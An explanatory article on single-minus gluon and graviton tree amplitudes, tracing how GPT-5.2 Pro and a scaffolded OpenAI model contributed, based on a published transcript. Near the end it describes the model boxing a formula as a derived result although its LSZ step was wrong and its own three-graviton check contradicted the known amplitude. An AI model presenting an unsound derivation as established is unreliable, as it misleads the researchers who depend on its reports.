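# GPT-5.2 Pro's role in discovering nonzero single-minus graviton amplitudes

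## Why these graviton amplitudes were thought to be zero

Single-minus graviton amplitudes describe collisions between gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity, in which one has negative helicity (its spin points against its motion) and the rest have positive helicity. A standard argument implies that these amplitudes are zero, at the first level of approximation, when more than three gravitons take part. In the preprint *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, dated 4 March 2026, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed that the amplitudes are nonzero for certain special alignments of the momenta, however many gravitons there are.

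The preprint has five authors: Alfredo Guevara of the Institute for Advanced Study, Alexandru Lupsasca of Vanderbilt University and OpenAI, David Skinner of Cambridge, Andrew Strominger of Harvard, and Kevin Weil of OpenAI. One sentence in it credits the language model GPT-5.2 Pro and a newer internal OpenAI model with a significant role "at all stages of this project". According to OpenAI's announcement, *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the physicists gave GPT-5.2 Pro their February paper on the corresponding amplitudes for gluons and asked for the gravitational version, and the model both solved the problem and drafted a paper. OpenAI (2026) also published the first conversation, which runs to 110 pages, so an outsider can partly determine who did what. This is rarely possible for a result in theoretical physics. Following the record requires some of the physics,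 starting with the argument that these amplitudes are zero.

### Gravitons, gluons and tree amplitudes

Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and Yang–Mills theory describes them. Gluons and gravitons are both massless, so each has only two spin states, with the spin either along the direction of motion or against it. A gluon has helicity +1 or −1, and a graviton has helicity +2 or −2. Physicists usually write their formulas as if every particle were outgoing, so they reverse the momentum and helicity of incoming particles. This section uses "negative helicity" according to that convention.

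Physicists use a scattering amplitude to compute the probability that a given set of incoming particles produces a given set of outgoing ones. The usual method is to draw every way in which the particles can merge and split (the Feynman diagrams), turn each diagram into an algebraic expression, and add up the expressions. A tree-level calculation keeps only the diagrams without closed loops, but even this is a lot of work. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026), which has the same five authors as the graviton paper, points out that the number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of particles.

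The sums still often simplify to a very short expression. When two gluons have negative helicity and the rest positive, the tree amplitude is a single fraction, the Parke–Taylor formula. Physicists call these amplitudes "maximally helicity violating", or MHV, because two was thought to be the smallest number of negative helicities that gives a nonzero amplitude.

### Spinor brackets

The argument for zero needs one piece of notation. A momentum has four components, and one can arrange them in a 2×2 matrix whose determinant is the squared momentum p². For a massless particle p² = 0, and a 2×2 matrix with zero determinant factorises into a column times a row:

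p = λ λ̃

The two-component objects λ and λ̃ are spinors, also written |i⟩ and |i] for particle i. From two particles one can form two antisymmetric products, the angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ out of λᵢ and λⱼ, and the square bracket [ij] out of λ̃ᵢ and λ̃ⱼ. Antisymmetry means that ⟨ii⟩ = [ii] = 0, a fact on which the argument leans. The product of the two brackets is the squared sum of the momenta:

(pᵢ + pⱼ)² = ⟨ij⟩[ij]

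Both preprints fix a convenient frame, λ = (1, z) and λ̃ = ω(1, z̃). The number ω sets the size of the momentum, and its sign separates incoming from outgoing particles; z and z̃ together give the direction. In this frame the brackets become

⟨ij⟩ = zᵢ − zⱼ,  [ij] = ωᵢωⱼ(z̃ᵢ − z̃ⱼ)

so an angle bracket is just the distance between two particles in z, and a square bracket is their distance in z̃, weighted by the two ω's.

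The spacetime determines how much the two kinds of bracket can differ. For real momenta in ordinary spacetime, with one time and three space directions, they are complex conjugates up to a sign (reviewed in Dixon 2011, *Scattering amplitudes*). They therefore have the same magnitude, so if one vanishes, the other does too. This happens when the two particles travel exactly parallel.

Theorists often work instead in Klein signature, a spacetime with two time and two space directions. There λ and λ̃ are real and independent, so [ij] can take any value when ⟨ij⟩ is zero. Real spacetime has only one time direction, but the Feynman rules still make sense in Klein signature, and working there reveals structure that the conjugation rule hides.

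### Counting powers of momentum

The argument is easiest to follow for gluons. Each external gluon in a diagram contributes a polarization vector ε, which gives the direction in which the gluon's field oscillates. The amplitude is a number that contains each of the n polarization vectors exactly once, so each vector must appear in a dot product with a momentum or another polarization vector.

A tree diagram has too few momenta to pair one with each polarization vector. Momenta appear in the numerator only through the vertices, the points where lines of the diagram meet. A three-gluon vertex contributes one power of momentum and a four-gluon vertex contributes none. A tree diagram with n external lines has at most n − 2 vertices, so at most n − 2 momenta are available for n polarization vectors, and at least two of the vectors have to pair with each other. *TASI Lectures on Scattering Amplitudes*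 (2017) gets the same limit from dimensional analysis. The amplitude has mass dimension 4 − n, and a diagram has at most n − 3 propagators (the factors 1/p² for its internal lines), which leaves at most n − 2 powers of momentum in the numerator.

Every diagram therefore contains at least one factor εᵢ·εⱼ. The remaining step is to make all such factors vanish at once, which is possible because polarization vectors are not unique. With gluon 1 as the negative-helicity particle they read

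ε₁⁻ = √2 |r]⟨1| / [r1],  εₐ⁺ = √2 |r⟩[a| / ⟨ra⟩ for a = 2, …, n

where |r⟩ and |r] are arbitrary reference spinors. A different choice of reference spinor changes the individual diagrams but not their sum, so one may pick whatever is convenient. The dot product of two positive-helicity vectors contains the factor ⟨rr⟩, which is zero by antisymmetry. The dot product of ε₁⁻ with any εₐ⁺ contains the factor ⟨1r⟩, and this vanishes too if one sets |r⟩ = |1⟩. Now all the polarization vectors are mutually orthogonal, every diagram is zero, and the amplitude is zero. It takes no calculation to speak of, which is part of the argument's appeal.

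The same reasoning does not rule out amplitudes with two negative helicities, which are nonzero. *Scattering Amplitudes* (2013) shows that in this case one dot product between polarization vectors remains nonzero, and the n − 2 available momenta are exactly enough to pair with the other n − 2 vectors.

The same argument applies to gravitons, with the counts doubled. A graviton's polarization is the product of two gluon polarization vectors, so n gravitons have 2n vectors to contract. Each gravitational vertex contributes two powers of momentum, however many lines meet there, and a tree diagram has at most n − 2 vertices, so there are at most 2n − 4 momenta to contract them with. At least four vectors must therefore be contracted with each other, and choosing |r⟩ = |1⟩ makes those products zero as before.

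Miller (2026), in *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*, gives a proof specific to gravity that shows more of the mechanism. It starts from a current, which is the sum of all tree diagrams in which the positive-helicity gravitons are real particles but the last line, with momentum p, need not yet satisfy p² = 0. Multiplying the current by p² and then letting p² go to zero gives the amplitude, which can be nonzero only if the current contains a factor of 1/p² to cancel the p². Individual diagrams contain such factors, but they cancel in the sum. The only singularities left in the current have the form [ij]/⟨ij⟩, one for each link in a sum over spanning trees. Since these do not cancel the p², the amplitude vanishes.

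Specialists considered the conclusion settled. In *n-point amplitudes with a single negative-helicity graviton* (2015), Alston, Dunbar and Perkins note that the single-minus amplitude vanishes at tree level, and then compute its first quantum correction, which does not vanish. The lectures *Scattering Amplitudes in Quantum Field Theory* (2023) state the same for gluons.

### The case the argument leaves out

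The choice |r⟩ = |1⟩ puts ⟨1a⟩ in the denominator of each positive-helicity polarization vector εₐ⁺. If ⟨1a⟩ = 0 for some particle a, εₐ⁺ is infinite and the choice is not allowed. With any other choice, the polarization vectors are not all orthogonal, so the argument does not show whether the amplitude is zero for momenta with ⟨1a⟩ = 0.

*Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently*, a much-used set of lectures by Dixon, warns students against reference momenta that make a denominator singular. For generic momenta a safe choice always exists, so it was easy to regard the problem as a nuisance to avoid.

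Guevara and his co-authors examined the momenta that have to be avoided. They report in the gluon paper that, by induction on the number of particles, a single-minus amplitude can be nonzero only when every angle bracket ⟨ij⟩ vanishes. They call this the half-collinear regime. In the frame above, all the particles share one value of z, while their ω and z̃ values remain free. The particles are therefore parallel in only one half of the spinor data.

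In ordinary spacetime with real momenta this cannot happen. All ⟨ij⟩ = 0 would force all [ij] = 0 as well, which leaves a bundle of exactly parallel particles with no nonzero bracket from which to build an amplitude. Miller accordingly notes that the configuration is impossible for physical particles. (Whether a result confined to Klein signature tells us anything about real gravity is a separate matter, and physicists have taken it up since.)

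Miller's version of the proof fails in the same place. If every ⟨ij⟩ is zero, each factor [ij]/⟨ij⟩ in the current is infinite. The amplitude is then zero times infinity, and finding its value takes a more careful calculation.

Textbooks have long listed the three-particle single-minus amplitude as an exception to the rule that such amplitudes vanish. With three massless particles, momentum conservation gives ⟨12⟩[12] = (p₁ + p₂)² = p₃² = 0, so one of the two brackets must vanish, and the same goes for the other pairs. Either all the angle brackets are zero or all the square brackets are, so three-particle kinematics is always half-collinear. In Miller's formula, the current for two gravitons is proportional to [12]/⟨12⟩. Multiplying it by p² = ⟨12⟩[12] cancels the denominator, which can vanish, and leaves a finite [12]². Dixon explains that three-particle amplitudes of this sort, which need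 complex momenta, can be used to build all the other tree amplitudes of gluons recursively. But nobody seems to have pursued the possibility that the exception might continue to four or more particles.

GPT-5.2 Pro was given this loophole before it worked on gravity, which matters for assigning credit. The first prompt in the transcript OpenAI published consists of an instruction to read and understand the gluon paper, followed by the paper's source text. That text includes the vanishing argument, the forbidden choice of reference spinor and the definition of the half-collinear regime.

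### An amplitude that is a distribution

The half-collinear amplitudes are nonzero only when several quantities are exactly zero, so they must be distributions rather than ordinary functions. An ordinary function that is nonzero only on such a thin set would contribute nothing to any integral over momenta. The basic example of a distribution is the Dirac delta function δ(x), which is zero for every x other than 0 but so sharply peaked there that its integral is finite and nonzero. For any definite set of momenta off the half-collinear locus, the amplitude is zero, in agreement with the textbook result. But integrating it over a spread of momenta that includes the locus, as one would for a wave packet, can give a finite, nonzero answer.

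The delta functions come out of the ordinary Feynman rules. A propagator is really 1/(p² + iε), where ε is a tiny positive number that one takes to zero at the end. For a real variable x,

1/(x + iε) → 1/x − iπ δ(x)

where 1/x stands for its principal value, the usual prescription for integrating across the singularity. When x is not zero the delta function contributes nothing, and physicists get into the habit of dropping it. On the half-collinear locus the propagators all have p² = 0, and the habit gives the wrong answer.

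Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026) explain this most clearly in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*. Every tree amplitude in Klein signature, including the MHV ones, has a rational part, which is the familiar fraction made of brackets, plus distributional terms at half-collinear momenta. The rational part is usually so prominent that people ignore the distributional terms. In a single-minus amplitude, the rational part is identically zero, so only the distributional terms remain. On this account, the old theorem was correct about the rational part, which was all it covered in practice, but people read it as a statement about the entire amplitude.

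Sources disagree about whether the amplitudes can be nonzero for complex momenta. The abstracts of both preprints say that nonzero configurations exist in Klein space "or for complexified momenta", though a footnote in the gluon paper states the complex case only as a belief. Brandhuber and colleagues argue that the amplitude is zero for complex momenta, because the delta functions appear only after one restricts the momenta to real values. The footnote gives no reason for its view, so the result seems safer to claim in Klein space.

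### The stripped amplitude

Much of a half-collinear amplitude is the same in every case, and one can factor it out. In the frame above, with graviton n as the one of negative helicity, Guevara and colleagues write

𝓜ₙ = i²⁻ⁿ · M₁…ₙ · δ(z₁ − zₙ) δ(z₂ − zₙ) ⋯ δ(zₙ₋₁ − zₙ) · δ²(λ̃₁ + λ̃₂ + … + λ̃ₙ)

The n − 1 delta functions in z confine the amplitude to the half-collinear regime, and the last factor imposes the rest of momentum conservation. Outside this frame, the amplitude has another prefactor, a ratio of angle brackets with a reference spinor. Rescaling λ by a number and λ̃ by its inverse leaves the momentum unchanged, and the prefactor makes the amplitude scale as the helicities require. The remaining factor, M₁…ₙ, is the stripped amplitude. It depends only on the ω's and z̃'s and is unchanged by any relabelling of the gravitons, including one that exchanges the negative-helicity graviton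 with another. The preprint is devoted to finding M. The corresponding quantity for gluons is written A.

Counting delta functions helps to explain why only the three-particle case was familiar. An ordinary amplitude has four, one for each component of momentum conservation. The half-collinear amplitude for n gravitons has (n − 1) + 2 = n + 1, so the three-graviton amplitude has the usual four. Each additional graviton adds one more constraint on the momenta beyond momentum conservation, so someone who works with generic momenta will never encounter these larger amplitudes.

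For three gravitons the stripped amplitude is M₁₂₃ = |[12]|. (This agrees with Miller's [12]², because rewriting the four delta functions of momentum conservation in the form above costs a factor 1/|[12]|.) The first case in which the textbook answer was zero is n = 4, where the preprint has

M₁₂₃₄ = ½ ( |[12]| |[34]| + |[13]| |[24]| + |[14]| |[23]| )

The stripped amplitude is straightforward to evaluate in a small example. If three outgoing gravitons each have ω = 1, with z̃ = 0, 1 and 5, momentum conservation fixes the fourth, incoming graviton at ω = −3 and z̃ = 2. All four have the same z. The square brackets have magnitudes |[12]| = 1, |[34]| = 9, |[13]| = 5, |[24]| = 3, |[14]| = 6 and |[23]| = 4, so the stripped amplitude is ½(9 + 15 + 24) = 24.

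For larger n the general expression becomes unwieldy quickly, although for one restricted range of momenta it shrinks to a simple product.

### A puzzle in self-dual gravity

These amplitudes are of interest not only because they correct a textbook statement but also because of self-dual gravity, a simplified relative of Einstein's theory. Self-dual gravity keeps only spacetimes whose curvature equals its own dual, which is the curvature obtained by exchanging complementary pairs of directions. In ordinary spacetime this condition contains a factor of i, so every curved solution is complex. In Klein signature the factor of i is absent, and real solutions exist. The only gravitational waves in such a spacetime have positive helicity. The quantum version of the theory is finite, and its quantum corrections stop after one loop, so theorists use it as a testing ground for quantum gravity.

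In the 1970s Roger Penrose solved the classical theory with his twistor methods, which replace points of spacetime with points of a more convenient space. The solutions are nontrivial, nonlinear curved spacetimes. An infinite-dimensional symmetry, now called Lw₁₊∞, generates them from empty space.

In the formulation that Miller reviews, self-dual gravity has only one kind of vertex, which joins two positive-helicity lines and one negative-helicity line. Each internal line connects a positive end to a negative end. A tree with V vertices therefore has V negative ends, and its V − 1 internal lines use all but one of them. So every tree amplitude of the theory is a single-minus amplitude, and it equals the corresponding amplitude in full Einstein gravity. If those amplitudes vanish for more than three gravitons, the theory has hardly any nonzero tree amplitudes.

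But tree amplitudes are supposed to encode the classical theory. One can build a classical solution by adding a few weak plane waves, feeding the sum into the nonlinear equation of motion to find the first correction, feeding that back in, and so on. The successive corrections are the currents described earlier, and they yield the amplitudes when the last line becomes a real particle. Guevara and colleagues therefore call it a conundrum that solutions as rich as Penrose's could be encoded in amplitudes that are nearly all zero. The gluon paper describes the same puzzle in self-dual Yang–Mills theory.

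The puzzle is perhaps a little less sharp than this suggests. Miller's currents are not zero, and they have plenty of structure for generic momenta. The part that would emerge from the collision as new radiation does vanish, so generic waves interact while they overlap and then pass on unscattered. Still, anyone who wanted to describe the theory through its amplitudes alone, as a good deal of recent work on quantum gravity tries to do, had almost nothing to work with.

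The half-collinear amplitudes supply what was missing, since there is a nonzero one for every number of gravitons. In the restricted range of momenta where the formula is simple, the preprint also derives them from the three-graviton amplitude using Lw₁₊∞, under some assumptions about their smoothness. This parallels the way Penrose's symmetry generates curved solutions from the vacuum. The preprint does not reconstruct one of Penrose's spacetimes from the amplitudes, however, so it seems fair to say that they only potentially resolve the puzzle in gravity. The gluon paper makes a similarly qualified claim, that its own amplitudes "potentially" resolve the corresponding puzzle in Yang–Mills theory.

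## The gluon result of February 2026 and what it passed on

The graviton preprint takes most of its method from the gluon paper, which appeared about three weeks earlier. Three of the gluon paper's authors, Guevara, Skinner and Strominger, had realised about a year before that single-minus gluon amplitudes need not vanish, and had been looking for a usable formula since. In a footnote, Guevara and colleagues credit Edward Witten with noting that these amplitudes sit at a single point of twistor space. OpenAI's announcement of the gluon paper, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), quotes Nima Arkani-Hamed of the Institute for Advanced Study, who first encountered such degenerate processes about fifteen years ago.

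### The amplitudes the physicists computed

Each gluon carries a colour charge, and physicists split the full gluon amplitude into pieces, one for each cyclic order of the gluons. The piece A₁₂₃₄ contains only the diagrams that one can draw without crossing lines when the gluons are arranged around the edge in the order 1, 2, 3, 4.

In the half-collinear regime these pieces, once stripped, depend only on signs. Write sg[12] for the sign of [12], which is +1 or −1, and sg[1, 2+3] for the sign of the bracket between λ̃₁ and λ̃₂ + λ̃₃. Then

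A₁₂₃ = sg[12]

A₁₂₃₄ = ½ ( sg[23] sg[41] + sg[12] sg[34] )

The five-gluon amplitude has eight terms, each a product of three signs, and the six-gluon amplitude has 32, each a product of four. Yet the amplitude is always a small integer, and it changes only when the momenta cross a "wall" where one of the brackets changes sign.

In Latent Space's podcast episode *Doing Vibe Physics* (2026), Lupsasca called Guevara the "unsung hero" for computing these expressions by hand, and said that nobody had got past six gluons. The physicists believed a short formula existed because the Parke–Taylor formula is short, even though it covers two negative helicities, where the calculation looked harder. In the spring of 2025 they gave their expression to ChatGPT. "It just fumbled," Strominger recalled in Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026).

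### What the models added

Lupsasca, a former student of Strominger's, had joined OpenAI in October 2025. He invited Strominger to visit in January and bring a hard problem. He expected the model to fail and hoped the failure would show how to improve it. The group started work on the problem a week before the visit and, by Lupsasca's account, had the answer before Strominger's plane landed.

They first asked GPT-5.2 Pro, the publicly available model, to simplify the five-gluon expression. Its answer was that the expression shortens if the momenta are restricted so that one gluon comes in and all the others go out. In these decay kinematics, the eight terms become a product of three factors. Lupsasca recalled a message from the model at some point that it had written a Python program and tried some 5,000 possibilities. The group then gave it the six-gluon expression, whose 32 terms became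 a product of four factors. When asked for the general case, it proposed a formula for any number of gluons. It worked for about twenty minutes at a time, over several exchanges, but could not prove the formula.

Of these contributions, the guess for all n was probably the easiest. Each extra gluon adds one more factor of the same kind, and one of the podcast's hosts said that even a beginning graduate student would see how the pattern continues. Finding the kinematics in which the pattern appears seems to have been harder. Lupsasca, a co-author who works for OpenAI, recalled that, as far as he knew, the model put that together itself, and said that the simplification is easy to rederive only once one knows it is there. In its post, OpenAI credits GPT-5.2 Pro with the simpler expressions and the conjecture, but does not mention who thought of the decay kinematics.

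The physicists identified the half-collinear regime a year before the model found a smaller region inside it. The show notes to Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* mistakenly credit the model with discovering the regime itself. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), a roundup by a competitor of OpenAI, more accurately credits the physicists with the problem and the regime, and the model with the simplification and the conjecture.

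The proof came from a different system. The gluon paper calls it a new internal OpenAI model, and OpenAI describes it as a scaffolded version of GPT-5.2, meaning the model together with software that keeps it working on one problem. It ran for roughly 12 hours. According to Lupsasca, the group stated the problem afresh and told the system which kinematics to look at, but withheld the conjectured formula. The system arrived at the same formula and proved it. The two systems are closely related and the second was told which kinematics to examine, so their agreement is not fully independent. But the proof can be checked directly, and the physicists spent about a week going through it, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper. Lupsasca said the proof in the paper is basically what the system produced.

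### The formula, and four gluons

Let gluon 1 be the incoming one, with negative helicity. For n gluons in the decay kinematics, the formula is

A₁…ₙ = ½(sg[12] + sg[23]) · ½(sg[1, 2+3] + sg[34]) ⋯ ½(sg[1, 2+…+(n−1)] + sg[n−1, n])

Each of the n − 2 factors is 1 or −1 if its two signs agree and 0 if they differ, so the amplitude can only be 1, −1 or 0.

For four gluons there are two factors. Momentum conservation turns [1, 2+3] into [41], which gives

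A₁₂₃₄ = ¼ (sg[12] + sg[23]) (sg[34] + sg[41])

In the graviton example used earlier, the incoming particle has ω = −3 and z̃ = 2, and the three outgoing ones have ω = 1 and z̃ = 0, 1 and 5. The same momenta can be used for gluons. If gluons 2, 3 and 4 take the outgoing z̃ values in that order, the four brackets [12], [23], [34] and [41] are −6, −1, −4 and −9. All four signs are negative, so the amplitude is ¼(−2)(−2) = 1. The longer expression with two terms also gives ½(1 + 1) = 1.

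The amplitude depends on the order of the z̃ values, however. It is −1 when they run 1, 5, 0, which gives the signs −, −, +, +, but zero when they run 5, 0, 1, which gives +, +, −, +. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (Heuveline, Ruzziconi and colleagues, including Strominger, 2026) later recovered the four-gluon amplitude as the limit of a calculation in a negatively curved spacetime.

### The recursion and its vanishing denominators

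To prove the formula for every n one needs a definition of the amplitude for every n, and the Berends–Giele recursion supplies it. It builds up the current F, the gluon counterpart of the graviton current described earlier. For a single gluon F = 1. For a longer list,

F₁…ₘ = 1/(p² + iε) × the sum over j of [1+…+j, (j+1)+…+m] F₁…ⱼ Fⱼ₊₁…ₘ

where p is the total momentum of gluons 1 to m. At the last vertex of any diagram a current for the first j gluons meets a current for the rest. Because the order is fixed, one only has to sum over the m − 1 places to cut the list. Guevara and colleagues note that this is essentially the equation of motion of self-dual Yang–Mills theory.

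For two gluons the recursion gives F₁₂ = [12]/(⟨12⟩[12] + iε), which is 1/⟨12⟩ with a small imaginary part in the denominator. For generic momenta the solution for m gluons is a product of such fractions, 1/(⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⋯⟨m−1, m⟩). LSZ reduction, which multiplies the solution by p² and takes p² to zero, then gives zero, as it did for gravitons. But in the half-collinear regime all the factors in the denominator vanish together, and the result depends on the iε terms.

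### The master identity

An appendix to the gluon paper contains the tool for this situation, which Guevara and colleagues call the master identity. Its simplest case concerns the expression

a₁/(b₂ + iε) + a₂/(b₁ + iε), with the condition a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0

Ordinary algebra gives zero, because over a common denominator the numerator is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. This fails where b₁ and b₂ are both zero. The condition makes b₂ a multiple of b₁, so both fractions have a pole at b₁ = 0. The fractions cancel if a₁ and a₂ have opposite signs, because the poles then lie on the same side of the real axis. If the signs are the same, the poles lie on opposite sides and a delta function remains.

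The general version has n such pairs. With delta functions normalised to integrate to 2π, as in the gluon paper, it reads

δ(Σ aₖbₖ) × Σᵢ aᵢ / ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ (bⱼ + iε) = i¹⁻ⁿ [ ∏Θ(aᵢ) − ∏Θ(−aᵢ) ] ∏δ(bᵢ)

where Θ is the step function, equal to 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones. The right-hand side is therefore nonzero only if all the a's have the same sign. The proof uses a Fourier transform, which treats the b's as energies and passes to the corresponding times. Each denominator then becomes a step function in time, and the sum over i becomes the derivative of a product of step functions. Integrating a derivative leaves only the values at the two ends, which are the two products in the square brackets. In the transcript that OpenAI (2026) published, GPT-5.2 Pro glosses them as every a pointing to the future and every a pointing to the past.

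The gluon calculation uses the identity twice. The chain of fractions no longer solves the recursion exactly when its gluons are half-collinear, and the identity supplies the missing term. It is a product over the places to cut the list:

V₁…ₙ = ∏ₖ sg[k, k+1] Θ( −[1+…+k, (k+1)+…+n] / [k, k+1] )

At each cut one compares two brackets, the one between the two neighbouring gluons and the one between everything to the left and everything to the right. V is ±1 if they have opposite signs at every cut, and otherwise zero. The other use is in the LSZ reduction. Where generic momenta give zero, the identity now gives V − V̄, in which V̄ is the same product without the minus sign inside the step function. (In the graviton work V and V̄ go by the names "retarded" and "advanced".)

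The full amplitude is a sum over all the ways to divide the gluons into consecutive blocks. Each division contributes a factor V − V̄, which treats each block as a single unit, and another factor for each block, built from smaller V's. For six gluons this gives the 32 terms.

### The proof in three steps

V vanishes in the decay kinematics, where every outgoing gluon has positive ω. A cut after gluon j splits the list of outgoing gluons in two, and each side has an ω-weighted average of z̃. For V to be nonzero, the right-hand average minus the left-hand average must have the opposite sign to the step z̃ⱼ₊₁ − z̃ⱼ at every cut. Multiplying these two differences at each cut, weighting the result by the product of the total ω on each side, and summing over all cuts gives the sum of ωᵢωₖ(z̃ₖ − z̃ᵢ)² over all pairs of outgoing gluons, which is positive. So the signs must agree for at least one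 cut, and the step function there sets V to zero. Guevara and colleagues read this as a causality condition.

The same argument applies to any run of two or more neighbouring outgoing gluons, so every block with more than one gluon contributes zero. The recursion therefore reduces to the one division that puts each gluon in its own block. The amplitude is then −(V − V̄), which equals V̄ because V is zero.

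V̄ becomes the product in the formula because each cut turns into one factor. At the cut after gluon m, momentum conservation lets one replace the bracket between the left and right groups by [1, 2+…+m]. The factor then follows from the identity sg(x) Θ(y/x) = ½(sg x + sg y), which holds because both sides are zero when x and y have opposite signs and equal the common sign when their signs agree.

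This short argument depends heavily on the decay kinematics, because if outgoing and incoming gluons are mixed, some of the weights ω are negative and the sum of squares need not be positive.

### What the physicists checked

The physicists also checked the formula by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion and several properties that any gluon amplitude must have. The amplitude must stay the same when the cyclic order is read from a different starting gluon, and it must be multiplied by (−1)ⁿ when the order is reversed. It must also satisfy the Kleiss–Kuijf relations, which connect amplitudes with different orderings, and Weinberg's soft theorem, which determines how the amplitude behaves as one gluon's energy goes to zero. When that gluon is the last in the list, the formula's final factor is the one the theorem requires, and the rest is the amplitude for n − 1 gluons.

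Another property, U(1) decoupling, holds because a photon does not interact directly with gluons. For four particles it requires A₁₂₃₄ + A₁₃₄₂ + A₁₄₂₃ = 0. The amplitudes worked out above for these three orderings sum to 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

Such identities guard against a mistake in the proof, as does the formula's agreement with the amplitudes Guevara computed before any model was involved. The identities alone would not establish the formula, since a wrong one might also satisfy them.

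### The step to gravity

In the introduction to the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues write that the construction "generalizes directly from gluon to graviton amplitudes", that it has a simple supersymmetric version (which Brandhuber and colleagues took up the following month), and that the results should transform under the Lw₁₊∞ symmetry. So the physicists had chosen gravity as a target, and expected the method to work there, before the conversation in the published transcript, where the first prompt contains the sentence about graviton amplitudes.

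The group may already have known that the extension to gravitons worked. OpenAI announced on 13 February that the amplitudes "have already been extended from gluons to gravitons" with the help of GPT-5.2. In March, OpenAI dated the graviton work to after the completion of the gluon paper. Both statements can be true if the first graviton results came within days, and Lupsasca said that the group could have released the second paper three days after the first.

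When the physicists set GPT-5.2 Pro the task, they told it that gravity requires two changes and that the manipulations are otherwise the same. Gravitons carry no colour, so their amplitudes have no ordering, and the recursion sums over every way of dividing the particles into two groups. Five gravitons can be divided in fifteen ways, whereas five gluons in a row can be cut in only four places. The recursion also contains the square of the bracket between the two groups, where the gluon recursion has only its first power. The extra power makes sizes matter as well as signs. With three particles, for example, the gluon amplitude is sg[12] and the graviton amplitude is |[12]|. The consistency conditions of cyclicity and the other colour properties are replaced by the single requirement that the amplitude stay the same under any relabelling of the gravitons.

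The master identity carries over unchanged to the graviton calculation because it involves only fractions and delta functions. The chain of fractions had to be replaced, since V, V̄ and the product formula all compare gluon k with its neighbour k + 1, and gravitons have no neighbours.

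## From the first prompt to a general graviton recursion

OpenAI published the conversation as a browser printout of a ChatGPT session titled "GR singmin - regenerate". The page headers date the printout to 28 February 2026, four days before the date on the preprint. Of its 110 pages, roughly the first 28 contain the source text of the gluon paper and most of the last 24 contain LaTeX code for the graviton paper, with the physics in between.

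The printout shows twelve replies from GPT-5.2 Pro with recorded thinking times, which range from 17 to 37 minutes and total about five and a half hours. It omits the model's reasoning. It also doesn't show when each message was sent, so the exchange may have taken an afternoon or several days. The person typing is not named, but was presumably one of the physicists among the authors.

The record is also incomplete. The line "Branched from Branch · GR FROM SCRATCH" appears after the fourth reply. ChatGPT lets a user open a new chat from any reply in an old one, and the new chat starts with the whole conversation up to that point, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature*. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match* adds that a horizontal line marks where the branch started, and that branched chats get titles beginning with "Branch". So the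 first four replies come from an earlier chat, whose title suggests it was a branch of a still earlier one. Anything else the physicist tried in those chats is not public. OpenAI's announcement calls the transcript the "initial exchange", but a reader cannot rule out false starts before it.

### What the physicist supplied

In the first prompt the physicist drew particular attention to the gluon paper's two appendices. The reply is mostly a summary, but it fills one gap. The master identity applies to coefficients that satisfy a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = 0. In the gluon paper, Guevara and colleagues list the a's and b's without writing out why they satisfy this condition. The model supplied the reason. For a row of n gluons with total momentum p,

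p² = ⟨12⟩[1, 2+…+n] + ⟨23⟩[1+2, 3+…+n] + … + ⟨n−1, n⟩[1+…+(n−1), n]

so p² is a sum with one term for each place to cut the row. The gravity calculation turned out to depend on a generalisation of this formula.

The physicist set the actual task in the second prompt, and supplied the recursion for the graviton current:

F_S = 1/(p² + iε) × the sum over all ways to split S into A and B of [A,B]² F_A F_B

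Here S is a set of positive-helicity gravitons with total momentum p, and F = 1 for a single graviton. The bracket [A,B] pairs the total λ̃ of group A with that of group B.

The stripped amplitude M had two conditions to meet, the symmetry under relabelling and Weinberg's soft theorem. The theorem has a leading and a subleading part, and the model was free to concentrate on the leading one, which the physicist wrote as

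M₁…ₙ = ( |[12]| + |[13]| + … + |[1n]| ) M₂…ₙ

for the limit in which graviton 1 loses its energy. (This lacks a factor of one half, which turned up in the sixth reply.) The prompt ended with "Good luck! You are a brilliant theoretical physicist."

The recursion in this prompt was most of the physical input. It takes the place of the Feynman rules of self-dual gravity, and nearly everything in the next four replies is mathematics applied to it, following the approach already used in the gluon paper. The prompt included no trees, no graviton version of V and V̄, and no suggestion of what the answer might look like.

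### A guess that met both conditions

The model thought for 19 minutes and went straight for a closed formula in the decay kinematics. Its reasoning began with the extra power of the bracket. Where the gluon calculation produces a sign, sg(x), the graviton calculation should produce x sg(x), which is |x|. Since gravitons have no neighbours, the model linked them in every possible way that joins them all without forming a loop. Its proposal was

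M₁…ₙ = the sum over all spanning trees on the n gravitons of the product of |[ij]| over the links

There are nⁿ⁻² such trees for n gravitons, so 16 for four. Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem turns the sum over them into a single determinant, which makes the proposal look attractive.

The formula also meets both of the physicist's conditions. Relabelling the gravitons only reorders the trees in the sum. In the soft limit, every bracket that involves graviton 1 becomes small, so the largest terms come from trees in which graviton 1 has a single link. Removing that link leaves a spanning tree on the other gravitons, and summing over the possibilities gives exactly the soft theorem stated in the prompt. The model called the formula "the right-looking gravity analogue to shoot for" and listed the steps still needed for a proof.

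The physicist replied "go ahead", and the third reply gives the same formula, in a box, as the result of a derivation. The first half of the derivation is sound. It solves the recursion for generic momenta with a sum over spanning trees in which each link contributes [ij]/⟨ij⟩. This is the form of the current in Miller's review.

The derivation goes wrong at the LSZ step. The model kept only the delta-function part of each denominator, one link at a time, and stated that a causality argument removes everything else. But the master identity is needed because these denominators vanish together, and one cannot take their limits separately. The model then attached the negative-helicity graviton with one extra link, which nothing in the recursion requires. Even if the recursion did require it, this would produce only trees in which that graviton has a single link, whereas the boxed formula sums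 over all trees.

Three gravitons are enough to expose the mistake. Under the heading of low-point checks, the third reply has

M₁₂₃ = |[12]| |[13]| + |[12]| |[23]| + |[13]| |[23]|

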